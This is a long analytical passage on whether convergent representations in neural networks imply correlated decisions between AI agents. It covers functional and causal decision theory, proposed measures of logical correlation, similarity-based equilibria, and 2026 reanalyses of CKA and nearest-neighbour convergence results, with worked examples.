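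This account allows for errors. If a calculator occasionally fails, or a predictor is right 99% of the time, the connection is weaker but still there, and an FDT agent can include the error rate in its calculation. A near-copy poses a different problem. If someone slightly changes a few thousand of a network's weights, the result computes a different function, which may or may not return the same answer in this dilemma. To decide, the original would have to work out what the altered function would return if its own function returned "defect".

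Each function has a fixed output for a given input, so at least one of the alternatives the agent imagines is mathematically impossible, like a world in which 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about them, and regard this as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians already reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. This gives some hope that the problem is soluble, but it doesn't establish how closely two networks' decisions remain linked after an engineer changes a few thousand weights.

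Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Oesterheld introduced as multiverse-wide cooperation, is a proposal in which the agents are typically near-copies of each other. The idea is that agents too far apart ever to interact could each benefit the others' values, because deciding to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere decide the same way. Writers on the subject call this non-causal connection acausal influence and treat it as a property of particular decisions, not of agents.

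The distinction matters even for very similar people. A twin who differs from me only in the colour of her shoes will presumably choose as I do. But if the only difference is that she read Lewis last week and found him convincing, she will defect whatever I do, although we would still agree about nearly everything else. Conversely, a stranger with a very different life might be weighing the last step of the same argument just as I am.

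Decisions can be correlated even when the actions look different. For example, three agents in a ring might each choose whether to keep a dollar or give it up so that the next agent receives three dollars. One gives by clapping, another by pressing a button and the third by staying silent. None can directly repay the agent that gives to it. But if all three see the choice as keeping or giving and reason about it in the same way, one agent's giving is evidence that the others give too. The shared picture of the world described in the previous section may therefore help but is not sufficient, because the correlation depends on how the agents frame the choice and reason about it.

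Supporters of evidential cooperation expect some convergence in decision procedures. If there is one correct way to reason, competent agents should find it, and if there is not, successful agents may still come to reason in similarly effective ways. This argument parallels the case for convergent representations. It is contested, and far fewer measurements support it.

### Attempts to measure the tie

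Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2020 that for merely similar agents "control should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases", then asked how this works. The pseudonymous writer niplav, who quotes them in *Logical Correlation* (2025), notes that there is still no established way to estimate logical correlation and tries to construct one. The motivating case is a program that returns the same output as an agent for entirely different reasons. Such a program seems a bad partner because a small change in the input would make the two diverge.

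The simplest formula in *Logical Correlation* compares what two programs return and also the intermediate states they pass through. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the outputs, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the sequences of states, $l_1$ and $l_2$ the numbers of steps, and $d$ a measure of how much two strings of symbols differ. The score is

$$d(o_1,o_2)+1-\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{\min(l_1,l_2)}\gamma^k\, d\big(t_1[l_1-k],\,t_2[l_2-k]\big)\Big)$$

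A lower score means the two programs are more closely tied. The sum works backwards from the end of each run, and the factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to earlier states. If two programs have the same output and pass through the same states, the score is 0. If their outputs match but the weighted differences between their states add up to 0.7, the score is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 0.5. Two programs with the same output always score below 1, however different their states are. When $d$ counts differing symbols, any difference in output adds at least 1 to the score.

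This ordering fits the motivating case badly. A program that reaches the same output by an unrelated method always counts as closer than a near-copy whose output differs by one symbol. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the output is a single choice, the formula mainly measures whether the two programs happened to agree, and it gives little information about what one would have done if the other had chosen differently.

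niplav calls the formula naive and offers another, which estimates how much each stored symbol contributes to the output at each step and compares the two patterns of contribution. It has its own failures. If one program computes the left half of an answer first and another starts with the right half, it rates them as very different even if they compute each half in the same way.

Readers raise deeper objections in the comments on the post. One asks why the measure should be a distance, when ordinary correlation can be negative. If an opponent always does the opposite of what the agent does, the dependence is −1, and the agent would get 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A distance has no natural way to represent this. Another reader argues that programs almost never control each other, and that they coordinate when both follow an identical third program, which the reader compares to a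 contract. On this account, one should look for a shared component that determines both choices, and the overall similarity of the two programs may be weak evidence that they have one.

### Agents that can see how similar they are

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem of measuring similarity by assuming that the agents are told how similar they are. Two people each submit a policy, a rule for choosing a move, to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Before moving, each policy receives one number that indicates how differently the two policies make the present decision. The number might come from a trusted mediator, or the agents might learn that the same code produced both of them.

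In their main example, each policy cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than its threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4.

If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, the gap plus the noise never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. If one player tries to exploit this by lowering its threshold to 0.8, the gap becomes 0.2. That player then cooperates only when 0.2 plus the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 60% of the time. The gap also reduces its opponent's cooperation to 80% of the time. The first player's expected payoff is 3 × 0.8 from the opponent's cooperation plus 1 × 0.4 from its own defection, or 2.8, down from 3. Neither player can gain by changing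 its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

The arithmetic resembles the dependence condition. For each extra unit of defection by one player, the other defects by half a unit more. This response outweighs the temptation to defect when $G$ is 3 and equals it when $G$ is 2, consistent with a threshold of one half.

Even so, cooperation is not guaranteed. If both players submit thresholds of zero or below, both always defect, and this is also an equilibrium. When Oesterheld and colleagues started neural networks from random settings and trained each in turn to do best against the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partly cooperative equilibria.

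The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for networks A, B and C. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. If the measure is constant, the only equilibria are those of the original game, so both players defect.

A signal can support cooperation only if it changes when a player's decision changes, and a representational score could easily stay the same. Suppose the players saw their CKA on encyclopedia passages. A player could alter only the final step from payoffs to move, without changing the layers that process the passages. The score would stay the same, the opponent would keep cooperating, and the player would get 4 instead of 3. Both players have this option, so cooperation would unravel.

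### Shared information between policies

Agents usually have to infer how similar they are from what they know. Meulemans and colleagues model this with an agent that considers many hypotheses about its whole universe, each of which specifies both its own policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$, including any other agents. Let $w$ be the probability it assigns to a hypothesis or to one of its parts. The similarity between policy and environment under a given hypothesis is

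$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

This has the same form as the pointwise mutual information that Huh and colleagues used for observations that occur together, such as pictures and words, but it relates an agent's policy to other agents' policies. Its average over all hypotheses is the mutual information, which measures how much the agent would learn about the other agents' policies by learning its own.

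For the two agents whose common tendency is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, each hypothesis has probability ½, and so does each policy on its own. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is log(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit. Once the agents know their tendency, the similarity is zero, although their behavior has not changed. Policy similarity in this sense depends on what the agent is still unsure about, so it cannot be calculated from the two networks alone.

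Mutual information also differs from dependence in two ways. First, it has no sign. If one agent has the 90% tendency and the other the 10% tendency, and neither knows which is which, the mutual information is again 1 bit but the dependence is −0.64. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their quantity measures coupling of any kind, and could be high for policies that function differently. Second, it is measured over whole policies, which cover every situation an agent might meet. Two agents could share a lot of information about how they drive, translate and play chess, yet have zero dependence in a one-shot dilemma.

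Meulemans and colleagues name two sources of similarity, a shared origin and convergent solutions to similar tasks. Both create dependence through uncertainty about a common cause. One of their examples shows how an agent could learn that it faces a copy. Two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so each round is in effect a one-shot game. Each agent initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other as an independent draw from a wide range of policies. A copy always makes the same move, while an independent agent does so only by chance, so the dependence equals the current probability that the other is a copy. The agents cooperate once that probability exceeds one half.

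Suppose $\alpha$, the prior probability that the opponent is a copy, is 20%, and an independent agent would have a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect in the first three rounds. An independent opponent had only a one-in-eight chance of doing this, whereas a copy was certain to. The probability that the opponent is a copy is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), or 67%, and both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth round. Their agreement was useful evidence only because an unrelated agent would probably not have agreed. If almost every agent defects in such games, joint defection is weak evidence of a copy, and two copies with a low enough $\alpha$ will keep defecting forever.

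By the same reasoning, a representational score could matter on this view as evidence of a common decision procedure. Suppose every copy would score above some level of CKA. If an agent starts with a 20% probability that another network is a copy, a score above that level raises the probability past one half only if fewer than a quarter of non-copies would score that high. As the representations of all capable networks become more alike, a high score does less to distinguish a copy from an unrelated network. An advocate of the previous section's argument would have to reply that convergence also makes unrelated networks decide alike, which is the point in dispute.

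Meulemans and colleagues give a general reason to expect some policy similarity. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes much less information than describing one with two different agents of the same complexity. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore assign a higher prior probability to the universe with identical agents. They prove that the mutual information is always positive under their formal version of this preference, but this is a much weaker result than a dependence of one half in a particular dilemma.

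They also propose a counterpart to the Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, no player would gain by changing its policy, given what the others would then do based on known connections between their policies. Suppose two copies both cooperate, with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ that both defect and no chance that only one does. If one defects, the other does too, however small $\epsilon$ becomes. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. The players never defect in this equilibrium, so nothing they observe tests their belief about what would happen if they did.

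This differs from the *correlated equilibrium* of standard game theory, in which players act on private messages from a common source, as drivers act on traffic lights. A driver who runs a red light does not expect the other driver's light to change as a result. Such messages cannot sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting while the other followed its own message. Two agents trained on the same data might be correlated in this way. Each would respond to cues that both learned from the data, but neither would have reason to think that if it departed from the pattern, the other would too.

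### The causal denial

For a causal decision theorist, all of this concerns prediction and gives no reason to cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Sidney Nagel lost sleep looking for a justification for cooperating and found none, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Lewis thought even certainty that both players would decide alike made no difference. A CDT agent can use the dependence condition to predict what an evidential reasoner would do, but it thinks no agent should ask the question behind embedded equilibrium when choosing.

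The strongest support for this position comes from cases where acting on correlations looks foolish. Soares and Fallenstein, who also reject CDT, describe an investor with a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly, demands $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and the investor would refuse. An evidential reasoner who receives the demand concludes that paying would prove there is no scandal and refusing would prove there is one. It pays, because losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million.

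Paying does not prevent a scandal. An investor that pays receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, and loses about $100 million on average. One that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from scandals that would have happened anyway. A causal theorist can say that cooperating with a twin is the same mistake, though it looks more appealing. Defenders of FDT answer that the cases differ because the twin's choice comes from the agent's own decision procedure and the scandal does not. This reply supports cooperating with copies, but not cooperating because of a correlation that merely reflects a common history.

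Under CDT, similarity can still help an agent predict its partner. In the game where two players must name the same animal, a causal agent that thinks its partner will probably say "wolf" should say "wolf" too, and knowing that the partner represents animals as it does would help it predict this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a better prediction doesn't change what the agent should do, because defecting is better against either move. A causal agent can still favour cooperation when it is choosing a policy that others can observe. In the threshold game, for example, lowering one's threshold causes the opponent to see a larger difference and cooperate less.

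Cooperative behaviour therefore does not reveal which theory an agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues describe a learner that considers only what its actions cause, but gives some prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. When it plays against its twin, it sees the twin match its moves round after round, comes to believe that cooperating makes the twin cooperate, and so cooperates. That belief is false, although the learner's predictions about the game are accurate.

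### How representations and dependence come apart

For an agent that does care about dependence, the similarity of representations may be poor evidence of it, as two constructed cases show. In the first, a warehouse robot sees the world through cameras and a trading program reads only text, so their representations of everyday things have nothing in common. Each passes the payoffs of a dilemma to a decision module. Two teams wrote the modules separately and in different ways, but both modules compute the same published function. Neither agent has yet worked out what the function returns for this dilemma, and each thinks "cooperate" and "defect" equally likely. Because both modules must return the same answer, the dependence is 1, and both an evidential reasoner and an FDT agent should want that answer to be "cooperate".

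In the other case, two agents share every weight, so CKA at each pair of corresponding layers is exactly 1. Each agent's last step is a random draw, from its own source of randomness, that gives "cooperate" 90% of the time. Both agents know all this. They represent the dilemma identically, but their decisions are independent, because one agent's draw gives no information about the other's.

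## How far representations converge, and by which measure

The inference starts from the claim that the representations of separately trained networks converge. The evidence for this is largely Huh and colleagues' finding that more capable language models tend to have representations more similar to those of vision models. In 2026 several groups reanalysed largely the same models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, and they disagree about what is converging.

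### Why unrelated networks can score above zero

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two networks with nothing in common can still get a high similarity score. Maria Brbić, the senior author, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they started by asking why two random models that have never seen data should score as similar at all.

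CKA can be high for two networks with random representations if their layers are wide, meaning they have many neurons. Suppose each network gives every input a long list of random numbers. As vectors, these lists have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each network's table of dot products therefore has large entries on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small entries everywhere else. CKA is high because it compares these two tables, which look alike.

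Gröger and colleagues make this precise for two networks with independent random activations. Let $n$ be the number of inputs, $d_x$ and $d_y$ the widths, and $C$ the table of covariances between the neurons of one network and those of the other. The covariances are zero on average, but the sum of their squares is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

CKA divides this quantity by a similar one for each network alone. If both networks have width $d$, the result for $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.2 at a width of 256, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. The activations of neurons in real networks are correlated, so a real layer behaves like a narrower random one. Its baseline is therefore lower, but it still rises with width. Gröger and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed set of inputs, the CKA of two partly related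 random networks approaches 1 as they get wider, however weak the relation is.

Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this. Its expected score for unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on width.

Depth inflates both kinds of score. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. The best of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance, and deeper networks produce more scores. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their raw scores would rise with size even if their representations were unrelated.

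### Calibration and what survives it

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by finding out what score the same two networks would get if their inputs did not correspond:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
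3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below the threshold.

Shuffling breaks the match between pictures and captions without changing either network's width, depth or internal geometry. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent gain from size is an artefact.

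They applied this to 204 pairs, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | all dot products | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | dot products, leaving out each input with itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
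| Procrustes | positions, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | the ten closest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | the hundred closest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Calibration weakened or removed the trend in the global measures, which use the positions of all the inputs, but barely changed it in the neighbour measures. Video models gave a similar result, although the neighbour trend was clear only for the larger video encoders.

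Calibration removed mainly the trend, since all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The correlation of 0.45 for ordinary CKA is also not negligible. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships", which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say that it "refines rather than refutes the Platonic one". Networks that agreed on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on the whole geometry.

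The correction may go too far for the global measures. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the best score over all layers can remove a trend. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 where chance would give 0.2, and another scores 0.6 where chance would give 0.6. The best score and the best chance score are both 0.6, so the calibrated result is zero, even though the first pair agrees well beyond chance. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence "remains open", which seems right, because Gröger and colleagues showed only that the raw CKA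 trend is poor evidence for it.

### Shared relations and shared distances

Two networks can place the same inputs close together but at different distances. If one network's distances keep the same order as another's, but with small gaps widened and large ones compressed, every list of neighbours stays the same while CKA can fall. Gröger and colleagues tested whether networks match on short distances with a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and found almost no match after calibration. The test was weak because raw scores at that setting were near 1 for any pair of networks, so real similarity could raise them very little.

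*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching from CKA to nearest neighbours changes two things at once: the scale, from global to local, and the property measured, from how far apart inputs are to which inputs are related. To separate these changes, the paper uses a global measure that compares which inputs are linked and ignores the distances between them. The links come from each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs into one connected structure with the least total length. If the inputs form two distant clusters, the tree must include a link between them, even though each input's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

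All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size, as it did for neighbours. You and colleagues then added distances back in gradually. A link or neighbour that both networks shared counted in full only if its length was the same in both, after scaling each network's distances to a common range. Otherwise it received the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

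where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two lengths and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. The second column of the table works out the weight for a link that is 10% longer in one network. The other columns give the calibrated score as a share of the score without distances, and the share of model pairs that still agreed more than chance.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% mismatch | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Pairs above chance (neighbours / tree) |
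|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% / 98.5% |
| 0.0001 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 89.7% / 40.2% |

The falling scores prove little, since a stricter rule lowers the score of any pair that does not match perfectly. The weakening effect of model size is better evidence. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and neighbour agreement was 0.91 without distances, 0.74 at the loosest tolerance and 0.29 at the strictest. For vision models and the tree measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.85 and then to −0.17. Larger models thus agree more about which inputs are related, but agreement about the exact distances rises much less reliably with size.

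The disagreement over distances may be moderate. Keeping 85.6% of the score at a tolerance of 1 would be consistent with an average distance mismatch of roughly a sixth on the shared neighbours. Whether that is small depends on how much distances vary. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, many unrelated points are almost equally far apart, so a mismatch of a sixth could be a large part of the difference between a near input and a distant one.

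On this account, relations converge both locally and globally, and Gröger and colleagues should have distinguished relations from distances rather than local from global structure. The evidence against close agreement on distances is stronger than the evidence that relations converge globally. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of those that two networks' trees share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between their two measures. The remaining shared links exceed chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size. You and colleagues also caution that the tree does not capture the full global geometry.

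### How fine the agreement is

Even the word "local" needs qualifying, because in a sample of only 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a rather different vehicle if nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more pictures and captions, up to 15 million, and checked whether a vision model and a language model still produced the same neighbours. Their co-author Alexei Efros had already objected to the Wikipedia data.

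When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible. Scores for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection grew.

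The score for pictures and captions also held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of the total. That is about ten neighbours among 1,024 items and 150,000 among 15 million, so the models share something like a broad category. Koepke and colleagues infer that the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced agreement on fine detail, and the trend with language ability levelled off for recent models. Shi and colleagues attribute the falling scores at least partly to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. This explains the fall, but the models still lack agreement at those shorter distances.

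Most of this dispute concerns pictures and text. Two language models playing a Prisoner's Dilemma are a more favourable case for convergence, because both learned from text, probably much of it the same.

### Shared data and shared tasks

If similarity comes from shared training, it is weaker evidence of what other capable systems will be like. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared training causes similarity by training small networks, including an image classifier and a small language model, with controlled amounts of overlap in their data and tasks. They then measured how much knowing the overlap reveals about the networks' similarity, as measured by CKA. This mutual information was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together. Task overlap affected similarity even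 among networks trained on identical images.

Li, Vu and colleagues mostly used uncalibrated CKA, but they compared only networks with the same architecture. Width and depth were therefore constant, and the baseline similarity that width and depth create is unlikely to explain much of the result. The result is harder to extend to large models. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a later version of the study, reports that overlap is "positively associated" with similarity, with clear evidence in classification and weaker trends in text generation.

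The training objective also affects how well a similarity score on one set of inputs predicts similarity on others. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) note in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that two models can look similar on one dataset and less similar on another. A high score on encyclopedia passages may therefore be weak evidence that two models represent a strategic dilemma similarly.

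These findings fit the view that one reality shapes all networks, since it could do so through overlapping data and tasks. They fit equally well with the view that today's models are alike because their developers train them on similar text and tasks. As with the dispute over the Platonic reading, the difference between these views matters mainly for agents with no common history.

### Whether similar geometry means similar content

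Even if two networks had exactly the same geometry, it would not follow that they represent the same things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state could represent "dog", in which case the system is sometimes mistaken, or "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it is always right. The correlation between the state and its causes is the same either way. Measures such as CKA compare only patterns of correlation, so they cannot determine which of the two the state represents.

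Landau and Keren favour theories on which a representation's content depends on its function. In Nicholas Shea's version, what a state represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, and a system can acquire such functions through learning as well as evolution. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what representations do in particular tasks and tracing the mechanisms that use them.

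They also cite Gröger and colleagues as showing that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlations between activations and properties of the world. That overstates the result, which is about chance similarity between two networks. It shows that a similarity score can be misleading, but it doesn't establish what any network represents.

Someone who infers correlated choices from convergence can give up the stronger claim about reality. Landau and Keren themselves allow a modest reading, on which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. One can predict that two systems will choose alike without knowing whether a state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse", provided that both systems respond to the state in the same way. That condition concerns the step from representations to outputs, so the objection weakens that step more than it weakens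 the claim of convergence.

### What each kind of agreement would give a decision-maker

None of these studies tested decisions, so what follows is analysis. For some choices, two agents need only agree about which situations resemble each other to act alike. For example, an agent might decide by finding the most similar familiar case and doing what worked there. Two such agents with the same stock of cases will act alike if they pick the same case as most similar, even if they disagree about how similar it is.

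The one-neighbour score measures how often two models pick the same closest match for an item. A vision model and a language model would agree about 6% of the time among 1,024 items and 0.1% of the time among 15 million. They would probably agree much more often if each only had to name a broad category. Coarse agreement could therefore help models coordinate on treating a situation as a negotiation without helping them coordinate on one particular offer.

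Choices under risk also depend on how much outcomes differ. Suppose two agents must choose between a drug that guarantees a partial recovery and an operation with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of none. Suppose also that each agent's values correspond to positions along a single line in its representation:

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery | Drug | Operation | Choice |
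|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | drug |
| Second agent | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 7 | operation |

The two agents rank the outcomes identically. Each outcome has the same nearest neighbour for both agents, and their spanning trees are the same, so they score 1 on both relational measures. Their CKA is 0.90. They still choose differently because they disagree about how much worse partial recovery is than full recovery. In real networks, the distance between two representations need not correspond to a difference in value, so similar geometry is even weaker evidence of similar choices.

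The earlier argument that agents with similar expected values will choose alike has the same requirement, because agents can agree about order or neighbours however large the gap $\varepsilon$ between their estimates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal agent needs only the order of the payoffs to choose defection, whereas an evidential agent has to estimate the dependence between its choice and the other player's. With the earlier threshold of one half, an evidential agent cooperates at an estimate of 0.55 and defects at 0.45. Agreement on relations could therefore be enough for two causal agents to both defect, but two evidential agents near the threshold could understand the game in the same way and still make opposite choices.

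## Whether similar representations lead to similar outputs

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how later layers can produce different answers from the same representation, or the same answer from different ones.

### Two gaps in a linear network

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ to get a hidden representation $h$. It then multiplies $h$ by a second table $W_2$, called the readout, to get its output $y$:

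$$h = W_1x, \qquad y = W_2h = W_2W_1x$$

Only the product $W_2W_1$ affects the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

so the readout can undo any such change to the hidden layer and leave every output as it was. Rotations do not affect CKA, but if $Q$ stretches some directions more than others, CKA can fall a long way.

Three hypothetical networks judge offers using two numbers. The first, $s$, is 1 if the offer is good for the network's user and −1 if it is bad. The second, $o$, is defined the same way for the other party. A higher output favours accepting the offer. Network D has the hidden layer $(10s, o)$, and its readout adds a tenth of the first neuron to the second. Network E has the hidden layer $(s, 10o)$, and its readout adds the first neuron to a tenth of the second. Network F has the same hidden layer as D, but its readout subtracts the second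 neuron from a tenth of the first.

| Offer | Hidden layer of D and F | Hidden layer of E | Output of D and E | Output of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good for both | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 2 | 0 |
| good for the user only | (10, −1) | (1, −10) | 0 | 2 |
| good for the other party only | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) | 0 | −2 |
| bad for both | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) | −2 | 0 |

D and E always give the same output, $s+o$, but their CKA is only 0.02. Distances in D depend almost entirely on how good an offer is for the user, while distances in E depend almost entirely on how good it is for the other party. D and E have a mutual-nearest-neighbour score of zero because the offer closest to "good for both" is "good for the user only" in D and "good for the other party only" in E.

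D and F have a CKA of 1, but their outputs are uncorrelated. D gives a neutral rating to an offer that helps its user at the other party's expense, while F rates that offer highest. The second step of the inference, from similar representations to similar outputs, can therefore fail even when CKA is at its maximum.

### Which solutions networks find

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network do a task as well as possible. In general, the hidden vectors can be arranged in almost any way. To illustrate, they chose weights that placed items correctly in a hierarchy while their hidden vectors traced the shape of an elephant.

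Nonlinear networks can also change their representations while still assigning the same labels. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any training image. Some simpler changes preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

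Ordinary training doesn't produce representations like the elephant, and the same work suggests why. If small random errors affect a network's weights, the network does best on average when its hidden activations and readout weights are small overall. All solutions that minimise their combined size have the same table of dot products, so two networks that solve the same task in this way have a CKA of 1. Training methods that favour small weights also favour this common geometry. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to perform well on new data forces networks to share it.

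This helps explain why networks that do the same task have similar representations, but the inference to correlated decisions goes in the opposite direction, from similar representations to similar outputs. Let $MNO^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the outputs that the task requires, as far as the network can fit them. $O$ describes the task's distinctions among inputs, $N$ the strength of each distinction, and $M$ the output that goes with it. The table of dot products that Braun and colleagues derive for these small-weight solutions is $ONO^\top$, which does not contain $M$. Reversing the sign of every required output changes only $M$, so a network trained to accept exactly the offers that another rejects could have the same hidden geometry.

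If two models assign exactly equal probabilities to outputs, and the outputs meet a diversity condition, then by earlier theorems the models have the same representations up to an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that models with almost equal probabilities can still have dissimilar representations.

### What a proof of similarity guarantees

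*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. Under the paper's definitions, Network F is not a counterexample, although it looks like one.

Let $X$ be the input, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ two networks' representations of it, and $Y$ the correct answer to some task. The quantity $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ adds about $X$ for someone who already knows $Z_1$. As Almudévar and Ortega define it, two networks have representational similarity when neither representation adds anything about the input to what the other contains:

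$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

They have functional similarity for the task when the same holds for the correct answer:

$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0$$

The proof is short. If neither representation adds anything about the input, neither can add anything about an answer that the input determines.

Neither definition involves the outputs that the two networks produce. $Y$ is the right answer to a task, whether or not either network gives it. Almudévar and Ortega say that the networks' predictions need not match, and would be equivalent only if each network had a "perfect" readout, able to extract all the available information. D and F have the same hidden layer, so they meet both definitions for every task that depends only on $s$ and $o$, but they still disagree about offers. The theorem guarantees that the same information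 is available to be read out. Almudévar and Ortega's "functional similarity" is therefore different from output similarity, which concerns what each network's own readout does.

D and E also meet the definitions, despite their CKA of 0.02, because either hidden layer can be calculated from the other. To get closer to measures such as CKA, Almudévar and Ortega count information as available only if a limited kind of readout could use it. Two representations can then be equivalent for a readout that can stretch directions freely but different for one that can only rotate them.

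The theorem also requires exact equivalence, which a very high CKA does not establish. For example, suppose a network G has the hidden layer $(10s, u)$ and the output $s+u$, where $u$ is something unrelated, such as whether the offer came in writing. The CKA between D and G is 0.9999 because the first neuron accounts for nearly all the variance in both hidden layers. But G's hidden layer contains no information about the other party, and the two networks' outputs have a correlation of only 0.5.

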